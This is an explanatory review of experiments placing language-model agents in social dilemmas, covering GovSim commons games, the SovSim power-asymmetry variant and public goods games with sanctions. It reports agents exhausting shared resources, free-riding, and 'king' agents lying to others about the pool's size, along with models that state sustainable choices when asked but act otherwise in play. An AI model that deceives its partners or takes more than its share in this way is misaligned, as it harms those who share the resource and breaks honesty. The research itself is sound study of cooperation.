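# Cooperation and its breakdown among language-model agents in social dilemma simulations

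## What is a social dilemma, and how are language models placed in one?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. Fishing fleets that share a stock face one, and so do countries that share an atmosphere. Economists and psychologists have studied social dilemmas for decades by having volunteers play small games for money. Since about 2023, computer scientists have run the same games with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as the players. A program describes the game to several models in words, collects their written choices, works out the payoffs and starts the next round. Some groups of models use up a shared resource within a simulated month, while others sustain it throughout the experiment. The outcome depends on the model, the wording of its instructions,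 its partners and the rules.

The smallest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose once, at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Each can cooperate or defect, which means taking the privately better action at the other's expense. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a comparison of rules that might get models to cooperate, use these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

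| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 3. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting earns one point more either way, so game theorists call it the dominant action. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by one point but raises the other player's by two, so their combined payoff rises by one. If a player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, the player's expected payoff is 1 + 2q − p, which the player can raise only by lowering p.

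A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game. A player who alone switches to cooperation drops from 1 point to 0, whereas a player who alone abandons mutual cooperation rises from 2 to 3. When one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gains a point by defecting too. Yet both players would prefer the 2 points each that they get from mutual cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues point out that talk before the game leaves defection dominant, because a player who has promised to cooperate still gains a point by breaking the promise. This analysis assumes that the points capture everything the players care about. If a player also values the other's points, or their own honesty, the payoffs are different and so is the game.

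### The larger games

In a commons game, players draw on a shared resource that regrows only if enough is left. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes one set at a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, five fishers decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Cooperation means catching no more than one's share of what the lake can replace, which is 10 tons each when the lake is full.

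These rules create a temptation to overfish. If one fisher takes 20 tons while the other four take 10 each, the remaining 40 tons grow to 80, and the group must cut its next catch from 50 tons to 30 to fill the lake again. If they split the cut evenly, each fisher catches 4 tons less. Over the two catches, the one who overfished ends up 6 tons ahead, while each of the others ends up 4 tons behind.

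In a public goods game, each player receives an endowment and decides how much to contribute to a common pot. The pot is multiplied and shared equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. A player's payoff is (e − c) + αC/N, where e is the endowment, c the player's contribution, C the total of all contributions, N the number of players and α a multiplier between 1 and N. Each token contributed returns less than one token (α/N) to the contributor but more than one (α) to the group as a whole. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses seven players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, so when all seven share a pot, each token returns about 0.23 to its contributor. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends this stage with 32 tokens; if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. Players cooperate by contributing and defect by free-riding,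 which means not contributing.

In a donor game, players are paired at random, and one can cooperate by giving up resources so that the other receives more than the giver lost. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), each player starts with 10 units, and the recipient gets double what the donor gives. No two players meet twice, which rules out direct reciprocity, where players reward those who helped them. A selfish donor's only remaining reason to give is that later partners will see the donor's record and may treat a generous player better. Rewarding players known to have helped others is called indirect reciprocity.

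In a bargaining game, players divide a gain that they receive only if they agree. In the simplest version, the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Players cooperate by giving up part of what they might have claimed so that the deal goes through. The game fits the definition of a social dilemma only loosely, because a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. In practice, people often reject small offers. Vallinder and Hughes, reviewing earlier work, report that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, behaved much like people, nearly always accepting offers of half the sum or more and nearly always rejecting offers of a tenth or less.

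### Cooperation and coordination

In all of these games, cooperation means accepting a personal loss that brings the group a larger gain. Coordination means settling on compatible actions, which can be necessary even when interests do not conflict. For example, drivers who all keep to the right are coordinating, but none of them gives anything up. They need to expect each other to keep right, and once they do, no one gains by driving on the left.

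Lowering the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 3 to 1 in the table above turns the cooperation problem into a coordination problem. A player who expects cooperation now does best to cooperate (getting 2 rather than 1), and a player who expects defection does best to defect (getting 1 rather than 0). The game has two equilibria, and both players prefer the same one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together or settle for a hare each. Talking before play has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can help a good deal in a stag hunt, because a player who plans to defect gets 1 whatever the other does and so gains nothing by lying about it.

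Skill at one of these problems does not guarantee skill at the other. Tewolde and colleagues found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.2, regularly failed to find and play the better equilibrium of a stag hunt, even though the players' interests did not conflict. An older study that Vallinder and Hughes review found that GPT-4 did well in repeated games that reward self-interest, but less well in games such as Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

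Many experiments mix the two problems. Five well-meaning fishers still have to agree on how much to catch, and the right amount changes with the stock. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion phase for the four models that had managed the resource best, overuse rose by about 22 percent. When the agents could talk, they agreed in most conversations on a limit at or below what the resource could sustain. These agreements weren't binding, so discussion presumably helped partly by letting the agents coordinate on a number they all knew. A collapsed fish stock is therefore weak evidence of greed by itself, because the fishers may have miscounted or never agreed on a quota.

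### One round, as the model meets it

An agent in these experiments is a language model plus ordinary software that writes its instructions, stores its history and reads its answers. In the first month of the fishing simulation by Piatti and colleagues, for example, the software sends the model a page of text that casts it as John, who fishes alongside Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. The page explains the rules, with a worked example of how the fish regrow, and gives each fisherman the goal to "optimize his income in the long run over many months". It then lists the place, the date and a single key memory, that the lake contains 100 tons of fish. Finally, it asks the model to choose a catch between 0 and 100 tons, reason step by step, and put the final figure after the word "Answer:".

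The model writes some reasoning and a number, and the software extracts the number. The other four agents do the same without seeing John's choice. The software then removes all five catches at once, or, if the agents have requested more than the lake holds, distributes the fish unit by unit at random. A group chat follows. The Mayor announces what each fisher caught, and the software prompts one agent at a time for what it would say next, whether that ends the conversation, and if not, who should speak. Afterwards each agent writes a sentence about anything worth remembering for its plans, which the software adds to the list of memories and includes in later prompts.

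Other researchers change nearly every part of this routine. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give their agents no goal, only the rules, the record so far and a request for a decision with reasons. Tewolde and colleagues tell each model to maximise its own total points, and Vallinder and Hughes tell theirs to finish with as many units as possible. A model that defects when told to maximise its own points is following its instructions, and small changes of wording can shift behaviour further, so it helps to check the stated goal before interpreting any result.

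The history that agents see also varies between studies. The agents of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see their own choices, reasons and payoffs from the last five rounds, along with an anonymous record of everyone else. The software reshuffles the labels every round so that no agent can track another between rounds and repay it, and the agents cannot talk. Vallinder and Hughes hide the number of rounds, which prevents agents from reasoning backward from the last one. A selfish player who knows which round is the last will defect in it, because no rounds follow. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

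Models usually answer in a fixed format that software can read. Tewolde and colleagues label the actions A0 and A1, never name the game, and ask the model for a percentage on each action. Their software then picks the move at random according to those percentages. In one reply that they print, Google's Gemini 3 Flash still identifies the game as a "classic Prisoner's Dilemma", derives the payoff formula given earlier, and puts zero percent on cooperating.

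The model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, do not change during play. Many software agents in older research learned by adjusting their own parameters in response to rewards. A language-model agent in these games adapts only because its input text changes, for example when a bad payoff enters the history or a neighbour's promise enters the list of memories. If the software cleared that text, the agent would play as if it were in round one again. Generations in the donor game of Vallinder and Hughes also adapt through text, since new agents read the written strategies of the agents that did best before them.

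### Copies, mixtures and repeated runs

Piatti and colleagues had one model play all five fishers in each run. This is called self-play, and it shows how a model fares among copies of itself. But copies share habits, so if one leans towards an even split, the rest probably do too, and the results don't show how the model would treat a different model. Tewolde and colleagues therefore ran mixed groups, trying every possible match-up of six models (counting Gemini 3 Flash twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning).

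The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word. At zero, the software always picks the word the model rates most likely, and at 1 it draws words in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. Piatti and colleagues set the temperature to zero but warn that some randomness remains from the computing hardware and the companies' servers. Tewolde and colleagues set it to 1. A chance early move can have a large effect on later ones because every later prompt contains the earlier moves, and Vallinder and Hughes saw runs of the same model end quite differently.

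Researchers therefore repeat each game, but only a few times, because every run costs money. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three settings. A model's overall survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasts to the end, is thus based on fifteen runs, and a single run changes it by almost seven percentage points. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also ran most models five times, but their budget allowed only one run each for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. Tewolde and colleagues repeated each match-up three times and based their conclusions on totals across many match-ups. Large counts of individual decisions can mislead, because agents in the same run react to one another. Seven agents playing for fifteen rounds make 105 contributions, but together these are only one independent observation.

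### What people do

People contribute to public goods in laboratory experiments, although equilibrium theory predicts that nobody will. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' summary of these experiments, contributions start fairly high and decline over the rounds. Costly punishment, which means giving up some of one's own resources to reduce another player's, can sustain contributions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted for language models a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, in which people chose each round between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. Participants gradually moved to the sanctioning group even when they had first preferred the other, and by the final periods 92.9 percent had chosen it. For comparison, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use an average contribution of 18.3 tokens out of 20 from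 that experiment.

We can compare a model's play with the theory's prediction and with how people play, and the two differ. A model that never contributes matches the theory but not people, while one that contributes steadily for fifteen rounds with no threat of punishment matches neither. People who ask whether advanced AI systems would act together, which some writers expect them to find easy, can use these games to observe real models choosing between their own payoff and their group's.

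## Do language-model agents exhaust a shared resource?

Most of the models that researchers tested in 2024 exhausted the shared resource, often within the first month. The evidence comes from GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), a set of commons games that includes the fishing game of Piatti and colleagues. Some later models, including a fairly small one, keep the fish alive for the full twelve months. It is less clear why the others fail. Even capable models often ruin a resource when one agent has more power than the rest.

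### How much the lake can bear

In the fishing game, the remaining fish double after each month's catch, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. Piatti and colleagues stop each run after twelve months, but the rules they give the agents mention only "many months", so the agents can't plan for the last month.

If the stock is h tons and the group catches x tons in total, h − x tons remain, and these double to 2(h − x) by the next month. The stock does not shrink as long as 2(h − x) ≥ h, or x ≤ h/2. The group can therefore sustainably take up to half the stock each month, which is a tenth of the stock for each of the five agents.

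Going slightly over this limit empties the lake quickly, because each extra ton caught leaves the stock two tons smaller the next month. Suppose each agent takes 12 tons from the full lake instead of 10. The group catches 60 tons, and the remaining 40 double to 80. Another catch of 60 leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons but catch only the 40 that are left, and the lake is empty. At 11 tons each, the stock at the start of each month is 100, 90, 70 and then 30 tons, and the fourth month's catch empties the lake.

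Taking half the stock each month also prevents a depleted lake from recovering. With 60 tons in the lake, the group can catch 30 tons a month indefinitely. If it catches only 10 tons one month, the remaining 50 double to 100, and it can then catch 50 a month. Giving up 20 tons once therefore adds 20 tons to every later month's catch. Agents who have overfished need to agree on a temporary cut, and the right size of the cut depends on the stock.

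Emptying the lake in the first month is a poor plan even for a selfish agent, unless it cares little about later months or expects the others to empty the lake anyway. If all five agents take as much as they can that month, they get 20 tons each on average, whereas taking 10 tons a month for a year would give each of them 120. If four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes the remaining 60, the fifth still gets only half of that 120. Overfishing by a modest amount can increase an agent's total catch, as the earlier example of one overfishing agent showed.

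### The 2024 results

GovSim has two other scenarios with the same mathematics. In one, shepherds decide how many flocks to graze on 100 hectares of shared grass. In the other, factory owners on a river decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1 percent of the water. Piatti and colleagues report testing fifteen models, though their tables list sixteen. They ran each model five times per scenario, and the table shows how many of those runs lasted twelve months.

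| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Overall survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.7% |
| Eleven other models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Seven of the eleven lowest-ranked models, including Meta's Llama-3-70B and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, used up the resource in the first month of all fifteen runs. GPT-4o ranked first, only one run ahead of Claude 3 Opus.

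The overall rates average over large differences between scenarios. GPT-4-turbo sustained the fishery in every run but never the pasture. Claude 3 Opus did best of all with the pasture, yet ruined the river in the first month of every run. The scenarios share the same mathematics, so their descriptions must account for much of the difference. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because an agent has to track only the fish, whereas the other scenarios involve two quantities, such as sheep and grass. This explanation fits the results for GPT-4-turbo better than those for Claude 3 Opus, which managed the pasture at least as well as the fishery.

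A group can also preserve the resource but harvest much less than it could. In the fishery, GPT-4o's agents caught about 71 tons each over the year, out of a possible 120, while GPT-4-turbo's caught about 109. Some groups set their limits too low. In one conversation that Piatti and colleagues print, the fishers have just taken 49 tons, which a full lake replaces completely. Yet one agent warns that they are "cutting it close", and another proposes a limit of 40 tons for the whole group.

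### A greedy newcomer, and months without talk

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether a cooperative group could cope with an agent that had different aims. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months before a fifth joined. The researchers told the fifth agent that it wanted to make money, did not care whether any fish were left in the future, and was willing to break rules. GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, and the average run shortened from 9.3 months to 6.6.

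With the newcomer, the lake still lasted the full year in all five runs. Survival fell only in the pasture, from one run to none, and at the river, from two runs to none. Most runs in those two scenarios had already failed without the newcomer. The river typically failed at about the time the newcomer arrived. The newcomer may not account for all of these changes, because the researchers also changed the other four agents' instructions, telling them that they cared about their village and its people.

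The villagers could not fine or expel anyone, so they could only argue. In one printed example from the fishery, the newcomer catches 40 of the group's 80 tons in a month. The others object, and the newcomer agrees to discuss a more balanced strategy. An agent told not to care about the lake might give in because it infers that future income depends on the fish. It might also give in because companies train chat models to be agreeable. If so, a group would probably have less success against an agent without that training.

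Removing the discussion phase had mixed effects. The 22 percent rise in overuse mentioned earlier is in percentage points. Averaged over the results for each model and scenario, agents took more than the sustainable amount in roughly 24 percent of decisions with discussion and 45 percent without it. But the average run shortened by only about a month, which could be chance. Without discussion, GPT-4o still kept the lake alive all year, but its river lasted 2.4 months instead of 9.2. Agents running on Qwen-110B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, kept the lake going longer when they could not talk.

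When the agents talked, they mostly negotiated. Piatti and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to categorize every utterance, and it labelled 54 percent as negotiation, 45 percent as exchanging information, and 1 percent as belonging to a group that covered punishing others and making excuses. These labels are rough, since a researcher who checked a hundred of them agreed with the finer categories 72 percent of the time.

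### Foresight or greed?

Piatti and colleagues suggest that most groups fail because the models cannot work out what greedy choices will do to the group over time. To test this, they gave each model four sets of 150 short problems, with starting stocks between 10 and 100:

- Predict next month's stock if everyone takes a stated amount.
- Choose a catch alone, with the same prompt as in the first month of the game.
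- Calculate the largest sustainable catch, assuming that everyone takes the same amount.
- Calculate the largest sustainable catch without being given that assumption.

Scores on all four tests correlate strongly with how long a model's groups last. Prediction scores account for 69 percent of the variation in survival time between models, the two calculation scores for 76 and 82 percent, and scores for choosing a catch alone for 92 percent. But the last test is nearly the same task as the game, since a model that chooses a ruinous catch in the test will probably choose one in the first month too. The other correlations arise partly because weak models do badly at everything.

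Individual models fit the explanation less well. Llama-3-70B calculated the sustainable catch correctly in at least 97 percent of the problems that stated the equal-catch assumption. When asked only how much it would take, it chose a sustainable amount at most 4 percent of the time, and in the game it exhausted every resource in the first month. Claude 3 Opus solved both kinds of calculation for the river almost perfectly, but it chose a sustainable output in only 10 percent of cases and ruined the river in all five runs. Both models could do the calculation, but when they had to choose for themselves, they either did not do it or did not act on it.

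Llama-3-70B correctly predicted next month's fish only 16 percent of the time and next month's grass 76 percent of the time, yet it destroyed the pasture just as fast as the lake, so weak prediction does not explain the overuse either.

When tested alone, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time, averaged over the three scenarios. Piatti and colleagues take this as more evidence that communication matters. However, agents choose their first catch before anyone has spoken, so discussion cannot help a group that empties the lake immediately. GPT-4o chose a sustainable catch in only 53 percent of the fishing problems, yet its groups never emptied the lake, with or without discussion. This is likely because the game starts with a round 100 tons of fish, which makes the sustainable catch of 10 tons per agent easy to calculate, while the problems used many different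 stock sizes.

Piatti and colleagues tested the foresight explanation most directly by adding a sentence to each agent's memory. It stated the most each person could sustainably take and warned that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. They call this universalization, after the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Among cases that had not already lasted the full year, runs lengthened by about four months on average. GPT-4o and Qwen-110B survived all fifteen of their runs. Llama-3-70B, which had previously failed in the first month, survived every run in the fishery and the river, but its pasture still failed immediately.

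This sentence contains both a moral idea and the answer to the calculation. Silverio (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, repeated the experiment with newer small models and concluded that most of the improvement came from the number. Prompts with explicit figures consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* found that older models gained a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied.

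These results are evidence against simple greed as the explanation, because an agent that wanted as many fish as possible this month would have no reason to respect the sustainable figure. More likely, many 2024 models failed to apply a calculation that they could do on request. But the experiment cannot rule out that the models took the figure as a hint about what the experimenters wanted and followed it, as their training encourages.

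Changing the story can change whether agents sustain what they share, even when the underlying mathematics stays the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) replaced the lake with a shared house in which trash builds up. Taking out trash is a burden, and each housemate decides how much to take out. The house becomes unlivable if the trash reaches 100 units. Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, which all exhausted the lake within two months, kept the house livable for the full year in every run.

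Curvo and colleagues connect this with loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. Another possible explanation is that the models may simply favour large numbers. Naming a large number is selfish at the lake and helpful in the house, so a model with this bias would deplete the lake and clean the house whether or not its choices took account of the group's welfare.

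### Newer and smaller models

Curvo and colleagues also reran the original fishery, with three runs per model, and found the same pattern. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo lasted twelve months, while GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and the Llama models collapsed within two. They added DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Its agents lasted the year in every run and caught 119.4 tons each out of a possible 120. No openly available model had come close to that in 2024. Translating the instructions into Japanese made little difference to whether groups survived, though GPT-4o's fishery lasted eleven months instead of twelve.

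Model size matters less than Piatti and colleagues' results suggested. Van Erven and colleagues tested models trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering, including DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained to imitate it. These reasoning models outperformed general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, another small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, sustained the resource. It has 14 billion parameters, a fifth as many as Llama-3-70B, which had exhausted every resource in a month.

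Reasoning probably helps here because a far-sighted agent can infer that restraint also benefits its own income. But in public goods games, some reasoning models contribute less than non-reasoning models.

The models that sustain the fishery in these reruns are GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The DeepSeek-R1 imitator, a much smaller model, can also manage a GovSim resource. GPT-4-turbo's 2024 results show that a model that sustains the fishery may still fail with the pasture or the river. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

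A strong model can also rescue a weak one, within limits. Curvo and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o-mini, which on its own loses the lake in the first month:

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Average survival (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |

In one run, the only GPT-4o-mini agent caught 20 tons of fish in the first month while the others took 10 each. That left 40 tons, which grew to 80, so the group had time to react. A DeepSeek-V3 agent warned of the danger, and the GPT-4o-mini agent promised to take 10 tons next time if everyone else did. When three agents overfish in the first month, the same warning comes too late.

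Groups with four strong agents did not always last. Four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average, although GPT-4-turbo does as well as DeepSeek-V3 when it plays with copies of itself. Survival in self-play is therefore weak evidence of how a model's agents will deal with a partner that takes more.

### When one agent has more power

GovSim gives every agent the same rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) introduces a related game, SovSim, in which one agent may have more rights than the others. SovSim follows a 2011 laboratory experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker, who found that people cooperated less over a common pool when one group member had special power over it.

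Four agents share a pool of 120 dollars for up to twelve rounds. In the equal version, each takes between 0 and 30 dollars per round, in steps of 3, without discussion. The remaining money doubles, up to 120 dollars, but the pool collapses if less than 12 dollars is left. Each agent scores a third of a point for every dollar it takes and a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. An agent that takes 3 dollars therefore earns 1 point and loses three quarters of a point, for a net gain of a quarter of a point, while each of the other three agents loses three quarters of a point.

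In the unequal versions, three ordinary agents choose first, and a fourth sees their choices before acting. The fourth is either a boss, who can take at most 30 dollars like everyone else, or a king, who can take everything that remains. In the last version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool beforehand and can lie about it. Borah assigned these powers, whereas other researchers have let GovSim agents elect leaders or write their own rules. The table gives the survival rate over five runs for six of the eleven models.

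| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column reports SovSim results, which can't be read as GovSim scores. GPT-4o-mini survives every run in SovSim but none in GovSim's fishery. SovSim makes restraint easier by capping each catch at a quarter of the full pool and by paying agents directly for what they leave behind.

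The fall from left to right is more informative because each model plays under nearly the same rules throughout. Across all eleven models, survival dropped by 34.5 percent with a boss, 72.7 percent with a king and 87.3 percent with a king who could lie. GPT-5 had the sharpest fall, never losing the pool under a boss and always losing it under a king, after about four rounds on average. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash matched GPT-4o's perfect record with a king.

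These kings' choices were bad even for themselves. Suppose the three ordinary agents each take 15 dollars from a full pool, leaving 75. A king who also takes 15 scores 20 points, 5 for that money and 15 for a share of the remaining 60 dollars, and the pool recovers fully. A king who takes all 75 scores 25 points, then nothing for the rest of the game. The second king gains five points now but loses 20 in each later round, so a selfish king should wait until the final round to empty the pool. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king does roughly this, taking little at first and a large share in the final round.

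Lack of skill does not explain the collapses either. On separate test questions, GPT-4o-mini always chose a sustainable amount, and o4-mini spotted every false announcement about the pool. Yet groups of either model lasted little more than one round with a king who could lie. When asked to choose between a sustainable plan and immediate maximum extraction, all six models in the table preferred the sustainable plan at least 92 percent of the time. As with Llama-3-70B and the lake, the models answered correctly when asked but often acted otherwise in the game.

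Borah also had people classify samples of the models' written reasoning as concerned with the group or with the agent itself. Ordinary agents showed more concern for the group than leaders did. When GPT-4o was king, the share of its reasoning samples showing concern for the group fell from 90 percent to 50 percent once it could lie. Each percentage is based on about ten samples, so they indicate little more than the direction of the change.

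### Assigned friends and enemies

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added a description of the agents' relationships to every GovSim agent's instructions, but left the agents' powers, the rules, the resource and the discussion unchanged. Depending on the version, the description covered how much the agents liked one another, how far they trusted what others said, or how readily they followed others' proposals. Each relationship was mutual, and every agent could read the full list.

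The study ran GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, each in groups of its own copies, and combined survival, gains, inequality and overuse into one score. In groups of three, those with wholly positive relationships scored clearly higher than those with wholly negative ones in ten of the twelve combinations of model and relationship. Both uncertain cases involved Qwen-3-32B, and in one of them the negative groups scored higher on average. The effect can appear before the agents have any experience of each other. In a pair of example runs, a group with only friendly ties split the first month's catch evenly and sustainably, while a group with some hostile ties overfished straight away.

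Telling agents that they are friends does not reliably improve their scores over telling them nothing about their relationships. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same either way, and Llama-3.3-70B gained substantially in several arrangements. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B gained in some and lost in others. Much of the gap between friends and enemies could therefore come from hostile descriptions lowering scores. Shen and colleagues also found that telling agents they were neutral towards one another gave different results from telling them nothing, even though it ought to add nothing.

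## Do agents pay into a public good, and do reasoning models free-ride?

Many language-model agents contribute most of their tokens to a public good, but several reasoning models contribute much less, even though reasoning models tend to manage a shared resource better than ordinary models of similar size. In the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, while o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, contributed 5.4. This is not a general rule, since some reasoning models nearly always cooperate, some ordinary models rarely do, and one OpenAI model contributed more when it reasoned for longer.

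### What a contributed token earns

With seven players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, each contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to the player who gave it. If six players contribute everything and the seventh contributes nothing, the pot grows from 120 tokens to 192 and each player receives 27.4. The free-rider, who also kept 20, ends up with 47.4. If everyone had contributed everything, each player would have had 32.

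As in the human experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted, every agent begins each of the fifteen rounds by choosing a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the sanctioning group can punish and reward one another after seeing the contributions. Each group has its own pot, so the return on a contributed token depends on how many agents joined. In a group of two, the giver gets back 0.8 tokens for each token contributed. An agent alone in a group gets back 1.6, so contributing is the selfish choice and helps nobody else. An agent running on o1-preview, another early OpenAI reasoning model, made this calculation in round 14.

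Every agent receives another 20 tokens each round, which only members of the sanctioning group can spend on others. A reward costs the giver 1 token and gives the recipient 1, so the total doesn't change. A punishment costs the giver 1 token and takes 3 from the recipient, destroying 4 in total. Each agent earns 52 tokens for the round if all contribute everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes or punishes. Punishing is itself a social dilemma, because the punisher pays while the whole group benefits if a free-rider starts contributing more.

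### Contributions by model

The table lists the four ordinary models first, then the reasoning models. Free-riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer in a round.

| Model | Mean contribution | Chose sanctioning group | Free-riding | Punishments per reward | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 5 |
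| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 1 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 5 |

Every ordinary model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. But the reasoning models all come from OpenAI, and o3-mini accounts for three of their five rows. Within o3-mini, contributions rise with reasoning effort, whereas we would expect them to fall if more reasoning simply meant more free-riding. The low-effort and medium-effort figures come from five runs each. The high-effort figure comes from one run, in which agents contributed at least 15 tokens about two thirds of the time and 5 or fewer about 30 percent of the time.

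That high-effort group also earned the least in the table, about 37 tokens per agent per round, which is less than the 40 that agents get if they do nothing. Under these rules, only punishment can pull the average below 40, so the agents must have destroyed more through punishment than they gained through contributions. GPT-4o's agents contributed less than Llama-3.3-70B's but earned the most, about 48 tokens, because they almost never punished.

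Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also sorted the models by how their contributions changed over the rounds. All four ordinary models became more cooperative. One Llama-3.3-70B agent contributed 10 tokens in round one, 18 in round three and 20 in round six. o1-mini became less cooperative. One of its agents contributed 10 tokens in the sanctioning group in round one and was punished so many times that it ended the round about 11 tokens in debt. It then moved to the other group, contributed nothing, and was still free-riding in round ten.

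At low and medium effort, o3-mini's behavior hardly changed. In a medium-effort run that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues quote, all seven agents contributed exactly 10 tokens in every round, and one repeatedly justified this as the group's stable pattern. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between cooperating and defecting. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call both "unstable", based on one group of seven agents each.

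The agents' written reasons match their behaviour. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the reasons. It found arguments for cooperation in 91.5 percent of contribution decisions by the increasingly cooperative models, and talk of free-riding in 0.1 percent. For o1-mini, the figures were 28.1 and 28.3 percent. Such text is weak evidence of what caused a choice, because a model can write one thing and do another. For example, an o1-preview agent argued for contributing all 20 tokens in the last round and then contributed 10.

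The contrast between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini persisted across changes to the multiplier, punishments and endowment, though each variation had only one run and Llama's contributions barely changed with the multiplier. When the prompt described the game as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69 to 46 percent.

### Comparison with people

*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reports that the human average of 18.3 tokens is for people in the sanctioning group only, and that people in the other group contributed 2.9. Llama-3.3-70B's average is level with the 18.3 figure, and every other model's is below it. The models' averages cover both groups, so this comparison is fair for Llama-3.3-70B, whose agents nearly always chose sanctions, but not for o1-mini, whose agents mostly didn't.

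People's contributions also vary by location. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the original experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results met all of the paper's criteria for a successful replication in five laboratories and were weaker in the other two. In the final round, average contributions in the sanctioning group ranged from 10.7 tokens in Valencia to 19.8 in Zurich. A model that averages 14 tokens is therefore not clearly less cooperative than people.

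Human players, like the o1-mini agents, had good reason to dislike sanctions at first. Only 36.9 percent chose the sanctioning group in the first round, and they earned an average of 38.1 tokens, compared with 44.4 in the other group. But a minority contributed heavily and punished free-riders even at a loss. From round five, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free-riders outside it, and most people moved there. The group of seven o1-mini copies probably had no such minority. Once its agents learned to avoid punishment by leaving, few remained to make the sanctioning group worth joining.

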